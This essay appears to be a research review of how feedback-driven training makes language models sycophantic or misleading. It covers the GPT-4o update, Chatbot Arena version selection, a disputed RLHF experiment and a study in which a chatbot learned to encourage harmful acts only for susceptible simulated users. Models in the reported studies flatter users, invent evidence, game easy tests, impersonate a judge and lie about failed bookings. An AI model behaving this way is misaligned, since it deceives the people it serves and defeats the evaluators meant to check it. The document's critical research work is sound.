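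None of this requires the policy to model an evaluator, since the rule "agree with the user" already produces different answers for different users. The policy doesn't have to treat the user's view as a preference either, because an opinion can be evidence about the answer. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to separate these possibilities by presenting the same belief as the user's own or as a third party's. If the model shifts further towards the belief when it is the user's, the content of the belief alone can't explain the difference.

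In a similar comparison, Yao and colleagues found that models were generally swayed more by a user who insisted on an answer than by a professor who did. But this was already true of pretrained models, which nobody had rewarded for pleasing users. Giving more weight to the user's view is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to exploit its evaluators.

A better test would keep the user's stated view the same and change what the user rewards. A prompt could say that the user believes a false claim but gives high ratings to people who correct it. A model that follows the simple rule will still agree, while one that predicts the user's approval will correct the claim. The small model that Harris and colleagues trained with descriptions of its simulated evaluator sometimes learned to do this. The sycophancy studies described here didn't test for this distinction in the assistants people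 use, so they provide no evidence of belief-driven behaviour.

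## Released systems shaped by their evaluators' tastes

Most studies of sycophancy test a finished model from outside, but in spring 2025 OpenAI gave an inside account of a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

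### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reinforcement learning for each update uses several reward signals. Some reflect correctness or safety, others reflect whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory of a person's earlier chats, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

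A hypothetical calculation shows how a useful-looking signal can do this. Suppose the original reward is 0.1 lower for a flattering answer than for a frank one, while the thumbs signal is 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal gets 10% of the total weight, the flattering answer still scores 0.03 lower overall, but at 20% it scores 0.04 higher. Training starts to favour flattery once the weight passes one-seventh, or about 14%.

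The evaluators were the users who clicked the buttons. They had usually written the prompt themselves, which Shapira and colleagues expected to strengthen a bias towards agreement. A click also records only how an answer seemed at the time. OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement issued a few days earlier.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model before release looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the launch process. It released the model,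 giving the users' ratings more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the training had just rewarded, the kind of overlap that Ziegler and colleagues had warned against. The expert testers were the only evaluators who noticed anything wrong. They were also the only ones who compared the model directly with something like the intended standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

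On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours to complete. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

Users' approval therefore influenced the update twice, once when reinforcement learning changed the model and again when OpenAI decided to release it. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model represented its users as evaluators, and a general tendency to be more agreeable would earn more thumbs-up ratings without any such representation. Memory could have let the model tailor its flattery to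 individuals. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Choosing a winner on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and became the best-known public ranking of language models. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to give each model a single score. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of votes against it, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The scores can compare two models that were never paired, as long as a chain of other opponents connects them.

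Votes on the site can influence a model only if a developer uses them to decide which version to release, or trains a model on data from the site.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated both routes using records of about two million votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. The team found that some companies tested many versions of a model under code names and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 such versions on the main site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March.

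Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high by chance. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice to demonstrate this. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, the company that ran the site, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. If these were ordinary 95% margins, the scores of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The test therefore shows how a company could climb a few places by entering a model twice and keeping the better score, but it isn't evidence that anything was wrong with the scoring.

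The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the researchers assume the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to under 52%. It added that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after release.

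New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a version that suits the voters, because they come from the same kind of people. In a second test, Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in the company's internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice what chance would typically produce, so voters probably did prefer one version. LMArena argues that a lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true only to the extent that voters' preferences match the intended standard.

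When a developer picks a winner this way, no model learns anything about the voters. Choosing one of 27 versions uses at most 4.8 bits of information from their votes, whereas training on thousands of preference labels can use thousands of bits. Voters can still favour a version that flatters or impresses them, but only if the developer has already made one.

LMArena also rejected the charge that its testing policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had published rules in March 2024 that let developers test unreleased models anonymously and privately receive the results, along with a sample of up to 20% of the votes. However, those rules described testing a model, in the singular, and LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would explicitly allow several variants.

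### Training on Arena data

Companies can also learn what visitors ask, because a company that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

To estimate how much this data helps, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each with a different share of its training examples taken from Arena conversations. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

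| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues suggested that the model might have overfitted to the site instead of improving generally, because its scores didn't improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. But this is weak evidence of overfitting, since there is little reason to expect example conversations to teach a model more exam facts.

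LMArena objected that no person had judged the answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. But that correlation comes from models built for general use, and it could be lower for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

The model also saw more of the puzzles and coding requests that visitors like to send, so it may have learned about the questions rather than the voters. Practice on such questions would help with any judge. To isolate the voters' taste, researchers could train one copy of the model on the winning answers and another on the losing answers to the same prompts.

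### The Llama 4 version made for voters

In April 2025, LMArena announced that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised "to optimize for human preference", and said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta's launch announcement had advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model that people could download. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

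LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the site tested it.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules at the time didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit", in remarks quoted by The Decoder.

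Here the developers deliberately catered to the voters' taste. Meta hasn't published how it made the experimental version, so it isn't clear how much came from training on preferences and how much from choosing among the 27 versions it had tested. The published contests also can't show how much the emoticons and formatting helped, since the two versions may have differed in other ways. There is no evidence in the contests that the model had any understanding of the voters. Every visitor got the same chatty style, as one would expect if the model had simply acquired a habit that voters tend to like.

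### Adjusting the votes

One way to make such habits less profitable is to estimate their effect and subtract it from the scores. The site does this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in style)

The difference in style might be how much longer A's answer is, and the votes determine c. If a model wins 55% of its contests against an equally good rival only because it writes longer answers, the ordinary formula gives it a lead of about 35 points, which the extra term removes.

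By August 2025, an adjustment for style was standard in Arena's rankings for ordinary chat. According to an entry from that month in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the new search ranking would not have one for the time being because style affected votes differently there. The changelog doesn't show how far the adjustment moves any particular model. The formula can correct only for features that the organisers measure, so if it counted only length and formatting, a model that wins votes by sounding confident would keep its advantage. And if longer answers tend to be better because they contain more, the adjustment removes some credit that was deserved.

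In May 2026, the organisers added two similar corrections after they began turning some ordinary chats into contests. They had found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

The site, which shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026, still lets developers privately test several versions of a model. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it marks a score based on votes from before the model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants a score published during early access must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and the site removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. These rules address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's, but a company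 can still make a model that voters like and release it.

Arena now also gives each model a range of possible ranks based on the margins of error. Under this method, Cohere's two identical entries would count as tied. Since June 2026 it has run a separate ranking for AI agents that uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files or ask the agent to try again. These signs are harder to influence with a pleasant tone, though they still depend partly on what users notice.

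### The goblins

Some odd habits in released models have sources other than their users' taste. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, people complained that it was overfamiliar, so the company investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but use of both words rose further with GPT-5.4.

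A second investigation traced most of the mentions to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Its instructions asked for a playful mentor who acknowledges the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone could make a model whimsical, so OpenAI looked for a cause in the training. It compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for other outputs on the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward came from a model fitted to people's choices or from an AI grader following instructions, so it is unclear whether any person liked the goblins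 or the reward favored them only as a sign of playfulness.

The habit then spread beyond the personality that had been rewarded for it. OpenAI thinks this was partly because some outputs mentioning goblins were reused as examples in later training, which made the model mention goblins even more often. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

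OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless clearly relevant. The public learned of this through the published prompt, in which the instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

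This episode comes closer than the other two to testing whether a model tracks what its evaluator wants. OpenAI used the goblin-friendly reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, so those instructions were a clear sign that the reward would apply. A model that had learned this connection would have reserved goblins for Nerdy prompts. Instead, mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. Goblins were always more common in the Nerdy personality, but training didn't make the model noticeably more selective about where it used them. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

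## A disputed experiment on misleading time-limited evaluators

Wen and colleagues directly measured whether people made more mistakes in judging the new version of a model than the old one, which the accounts of GPT-4o and Llama 4 don't show. They tested two small models, using paid evaluators who had a few minutes per answer. Their paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how rewards shape language models, called it "compelling" evidence that RLHF can cause harmful shifts in behaviour. Other researchers then examined the code and found faults that cast serious doubt on the results for one of the experiment's two tasks.

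### Two tasks and a clock

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had to choose an answer and argue for it.

For the second task, a DeepSeek coding model of the same size wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

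For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on screen. That isn't long enough to read the passage, since 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own inputs.

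The evaluators were fairly careful. Wen and colleagues started with groups of 45 and 20 people and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Evaluators also earned more for correct judgements. They never saw the same question twice and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

The reading model went through training twice, with different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, the other from 38,716 preference labels from Chatbot Arena. The results were:

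| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena labels | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per setting, so a change in accuracy can't explain the results there. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

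Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators and for nine of the ten students, so the averages don't just reflect a few gullible people. With so few students, though, the programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

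The reading model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsense, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible.

### A reward copied from the students' habits

No dataset of human judgements of programs was large enough to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote the programming reward themselves. They first ran a pilot study to see how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators often relied on small tests of their own, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers.

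The researchers ranked each problem's tests by how many of the starting model's programs passed them, and rewarded a program only if it passed the two easiest.

The researchers thus built the opponent model themselves, and the policy received no verdicts from students during training. *The Policy Cliff* wrongly attributes the misleading programs to a reward model based on human feedback.

Still, the trained model's programs often passed tests that the students made up while judging, which the model had never encountered. In one case, the trained model's incorrect program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to "predict and hack" the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that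 easy tests are much alike, so a program that handles small, ordinary inputs will pass most of them, whoever writes them.

Any program that passed the two easy tests earned the same reward, so wrong programs had no advantage over right ones, and it is a little surprising that correctness hardly rose. Suppose 35% of a model's programs are correct, 25% pass only the easy tests and 40% fail even those. If every problem has this mix, strong optimisation removes the programs that fail and keeps the other two groups in the same ratio, so accuracy rises to 58%. If instead the model always solves 35% of the problems and never solves the rest, accuracy stays at 35%, while more of its wrong programs pass the easy tests.

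The measured results look more like the second case. If so, training mostly replaced programs that fail immediately with programs that fail later, on inputs that a student is unlikely to try in ten minutes.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely even more on their tests. No part of the reward favored unreadable code, and the paper doesn't establish why the model wrote it.

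### Training on the true standard

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on correctness itself and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than before.

This comparison is hard to interpret for the reading task. The reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so the training did nothing to improve its arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The model would have become less persuasive than the models it was compared with even if they had learned from perfect judges of arguments.

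The programming comparison is much better controlled. Both rewards came from running tests, and the main difference was whether a program had to pass two easy tests or all of them. When the reward required passing all the tests, the students became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. This suggests that gaps in the two-test reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

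### Questions about a missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe trying to build on this work. They reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and at first got the same pattern as the original, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

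The code turned out to cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. If the model could only guess on those, the best accuracy it could reach was about 57%. It started at about 52%, so it had very little to gain by trying to be right. (The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, since a question's wording or a partial story can hint at the answer.)

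The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues found no mention of these choices in the paper. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs, which don't include the story, but most readers would miss that.

They then repaired the setup. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, which required switching to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also required the policy to reason before answering and gave the reward model a new prompt that distinguished verified quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original experiment.

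The training curves in the paper's appendix rise from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two options should give about 50%, so the starting 36% probably includes answers the model failed to finish. In that case, some of the rise would come from the model learning the format.

### What the repair didn't test

Chandna and colleagues also ran the new model and prompts on stories cut as in the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The cuts therefore can't fully explain the original fall, and the change of model or prompts must have contributed to the different result. This contradicts their summary, which says the missing information was entirely responsible.

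Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down. Wen and colleagues claimed instead that people approved more answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays near 50% while its arguments earn more and more reward could fit that description. Only human evaluators could establish whether it does, and Chandna and colleagues didn't recruit any.

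The same gap affects their main result. A model that is right 72% of the time might still have become more persuasive in the other 28% of cases. In the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved rose from about 22% to 35%. If the repaired model's wrong answers were as persuasive as the original model's after training, that share would be roughly 20%. Users would then approve slightly fewer wrong answers than before training, but they would be much more likely to believe any given wrong answer.

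The critics repaired one of the three settings. They didn't retrain with the other reward model for the reading task, although it never saw the story either. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end GPUs, and the critics could do only one run at a time.

For programming, they examined the code without rerunning the training. The code limits both the problem description and the program to 384 tokens, and roughly a third of the descriptions exceed that. They suggest the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read.

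### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the first version of the critique, published online in December 2025. They wrote that they had meant the reward models to be flawed because the experiment was about flawed supervision. They stood by the word "unintended" because they hadn't prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that shortening long inputs is common in widely used training software, and that many companies can't afford to do without it. Withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

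The first point is partly fair, since an exploitable reward isn't the same as an instruction to exploit it. But the paper said its result "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". It contrasted this with work by Carson Denison and colleagues, which it classed as intended partly because the rewards were designed to be hacked. By that standard, a result is hard to call unintended if its reward had flaws built in on purpose.

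The defence of the reward model is only partly convincing. Real raters often can't check everything, and the judgements used to train one of the two reward models came from people without access to the full story. However, those people had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The evaluators in the experiment had the whole passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

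The time limit on evaluators doesn't explain why the policy should see only a tenth of the story. A developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid this, however common it is in practice.

### What each task still supports

Nobody has challenged the human measurements. In the reading task, people with three minutes approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the model had mostly not seen the stories it was rewarded for arguing about, and the reward model had seen none of them. The result shows that training can make unfounded arguments more persuasive. It isn't good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when a model has the information it needs, and the one repaired run suggests that accuracy can improve a great deal in that case.

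The criticism affects the programming result less, mainly because training with the full set of tests misled the students far less, though it had the same length limits as far as the paper describes. The critics themselves wrote in December 2025 that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect.

However, a narrow claim still holds. Rewarding a model for programs that pass easy tests produces wrong programs that pass those tests, and students in a hurry mostly write easy tests. This is an unusual case of shared-bias fitting because the researchers put the bias into the reward by hand. The experiment doesn't show whether training on the students' actual verdicts would have had the same effect.

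A model can exploit its judge even when the judge isn't missing any information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Both models saw the whole problem, and the judge also saw the written solution. In the runs where the judge's verdict alone decided whether a solution was good, reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell.

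However, the model won in a way specific to an automated judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. A person would probably not be fooled by this, so the experiment supports the general pattern but does not show that the students in the programming task would be just as easy to exploit under other rewards.

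Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading outputs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when triggered, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets that kind of failure as a detector not carrying over to a new task, which doesn't prove that the model has no internal sign of its errors. It is equally possible that the model had no such sign because it couldn't tell that its program was wrong, in which case it wasn't hiding the error. Neither task tested what the model believed about its evaluators.

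### A clean repeat

A fair repeat of the reading task would give the policy and the reward model the full story and vary only the labels. One reward model would be trained on labels from people who had three minutes per argument, and another on labels from people who had unlimited time. Both would reward the argument as well as the answer, which the original comparison with the true standard did not do. If wrong answers from the policy trained with the time-limited reward model fooled new evaluators more often than wrong answers from the other policy, the time limit on the raters would be the likely cause.

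Showing that the reward causes this behavior requires changing the reward during training. Naboulsi found that open models fabricated citations 56.7% of the time after instruction and preference training, compared with 4.8% before it, and that a simple scoring rule based on surface features usually scored the trained models' output higher. But Naboulsi compared finished models, so the models' following instructions too eagerly could explain the results just as well as the reward could.

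The true answers should be used only to measure accuracy, not in the main training runs. Kenton and colleagues did this in their maths experiment, and also trained a separate model on the true answers to show what was achievable. The evaluators should be different people from the raters who supplied the labels.

The repeat would also need a larger sample. With about 100 wrong answers in each condition, the difference in approval has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A sample that size was enough to detect the original increases of 18 to 24 points, but it could not reliably detect an effect of 5 points, which might be all that remains once the faults are fixed. Getting the standard error down to 2 points would take about 1,250 wrong answers in each condition, and a more accurate model would have to answer more questions to produce that many.

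The programming task needs an addition that would take less work. Researchers could train one model on the two easiest tests, another on two tests picked at random and a third on the full set, giving each enough room for the whole problem and a complete program. They could then ask half the evaluators to test programs as usual and require the other half to include at least one large or awkward input. If the first model's advantage comes from the students' habit of writing easy tests, it should be much smaller in the second group. If it persists, unreadable code or something else about the programs must be misleading people too.

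## Singling out susceptible users in simulated feedback

In the study by Wen and colleagues, the model had no information about the students and freelancers who judged its answers, so it could not tell them apart. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has some information about each rater, because the same person wrote the earlier messages in the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would use this information to find users it could exploit. Language models played all the users.

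### Four settings and a loop of ratings

The researchers started from Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate about 128,000 opening situations for it in four settings.

In the therapy setting, a user with a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger asks the chatbot what to do. In the booking setting, the user wants a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. Users who go ahead always enjoy it, which tends to raise their later ratings. In the political setting, the user reveals an ideology through their wording, then asks for the chatbot's opinion.

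Another copy of Llama 3 8B played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini took both roles because it was more realistic. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single outputs marked good or bad, without needing pairs. The updated chatbot talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

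When every user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, played down risks and agreed with extreme political views. A bias shared by all users is enough to explain most of this behaviour. In the booking setting, for example, no user can see the error, so lying about it works on everyone.

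### One user in fifty

The researchers also created mixed populations of users for the therapy setting. Susceptible users, called "gameable" in the paper, gave high ratings to replies that endorsed the harmful thing they wanted to do. The other users preferred replies that were kind but set limits.

Each conversation began with a memory section, like the notes some chatbots keep about their users. It gave the user's name, age, job, history and character traits, and the traits indicated whether the user was susceptible. Claude had instructions to make susceptible users sound gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and to make the others sound independent.

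Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The average ratings, out of ten, show how strong the effect was:

| Training | Ratings from susceptible users | Ratings from other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| All users susceptible | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| 2% of users susceptible | 6.50 | 7.14 |

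The chatbot trained only on susceptible users gave everyone the same kind of harmful advice, and users who weren't susceptible rated it very badly. The chatbot trained on the mixed population improved its ratings from both groups.

Fitting an average bias can't produce this result. If a chatbot had to treat everyone alike, the harmful style would score an average of only 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 1.42 = 1.56 from the mixed population, compared with 6.74 for the untrained chatbot, so training would have made harmful advice less likely. Such advice could raise the chatbot's score only if it went selectively to the users who rate it highly. The behaviour is therefore rater-conditional, and it is clearly worse by the intended standard.

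The researchers also gave one trained chatbot two almost identical profiles of a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the profile described him as independent, the chatbot praised him for seeing the harm and suggested looking for the causes of his stress. When it described him as gullible, the chatbot blamed his staff and family and told him to yell more often.

Susceptible users' ratings rose by 2.2 points, about half the 4.3-point rise seen when all users were susceptible. The blog version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that these users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour in both cases. The replies may have been harmful about as often but less appealing to them. A developer who tracked average satisfaction would probably miss the problem, since an extra 2.2 points from 2% of users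 raises the average by only 0.04.

The blog version also argues that whether a model learns to single out susceptible users depends on how many of them are in the training data, not on their share of the population. If so, a large service might have enough of them even at a rate far below one in fifty.

### How strong a cue has to be

A profile that calls a user gullible nearly reveals that the user is susceptible. After reviewers suggested further tests, the researchers tried other cues, this time with half of the users susceptible.

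In one version, the only difference between the profiles was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Liking red doesn't suggest that a person is easy to exploit, so the chatbot must have learned the connection from the ratings. The researchers suspect that describing a user as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first.

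They then removed the memory section. The chatbot learned quickly when the users' first messages differed clearly. When the differences were subtle, it struggled to tell users apart from one message but did better after a second. In a final version, the first messages were identical, so only the user's next reply could distinguish them. In these last two versions, about 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, but so were 20% of those with other users.

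The ratings in the table suggest how sure the chatbot must be before harmful advice pays. Switching from the untrained chatbot's replies to the harmful style gains 4.31 points if the user is susceptible and loses 5.37 if not. The switch raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is susceptible is above

5.37 / (4.31 + 5.37) = 55%

The restricted Nash response works the same way, departing from safe play only when the opponent model is likely enough to be correct. If half the users are susceptible, a cue needs to be only about 1.25 times as common among them as among other users to justify singling them out. If only 2% are susceptible, it needs to be about 61 times as common.

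The planted traits easily meet that standard, but the subtler cues probably don't. If 2% of users were susceptible, and a chatbot singled out 75% of them and 20% of everyone else, only about 7% of the people it singled out would be susceptible, and its ratings would fall. The experiments with subtle cues therefore don't show that a chatbot could find a rare group from such cues. It would need better evidence, perhaps from a long history with each user.

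### The comparison with opponent modelling

A good poker program infers what type of player it faces, exploits weak players and otherwise plays safely. The chatbot behaved similarly. Changing the traits in a user's profile resembles the test in which Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from their program. Both tests changed only the information about the user or opponent, and behaviour changed as a result.

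However, the chatbot didn't have a safe strategy to fall back on. It gave independent users good advice only because the simulation made them reward it. The chatbot trained only on susceptible users didn't learn this restraint. When the first chatbot misjudges a user, that person gets dangerous advice, whereas a penny-matching machine that misjudges a player only loses a penny itself.

It is less clear whether the chatbot contained a model of what users would approve, because a rule such as "encourage people who have this trait" would produce the same behaviour. To investigate, the researchers took a chatbot trained with 10% of users susceptible and told it to examine its motives in writing before answering. It usually claimed that the harmful advice was good for the user, even when, according to his profile, thousands of doctors were certain the drug in question would kill him. It rarely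 wrote about exploiting the user's vulnerabilities.

Williams and colleagues call the usual pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They warn that the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers, so it is weak evidence for either account.

### Safety data, a judge and the standard tests

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

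They then used GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations before training and removed those it flagged as harmful. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce more of them. Among the replies that passed, slightly indulgent ones earned higher ratings than firm ones, and the chatbot seems to have extrapolated from that difference. In the therapy setting, the judge's rejection rate eventually approached 100%. Using the judge to block replies before they reached users would have worked better here than using it only to filter the training data.

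In the booking setting, the judge could see the error messages and had been told to treat hiding errors from the user as deceptive. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking instead. It told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge often let this through. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never suspect this kind of nudge. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the results, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, since the ratings still reward manipulation after each form of it has been removed.

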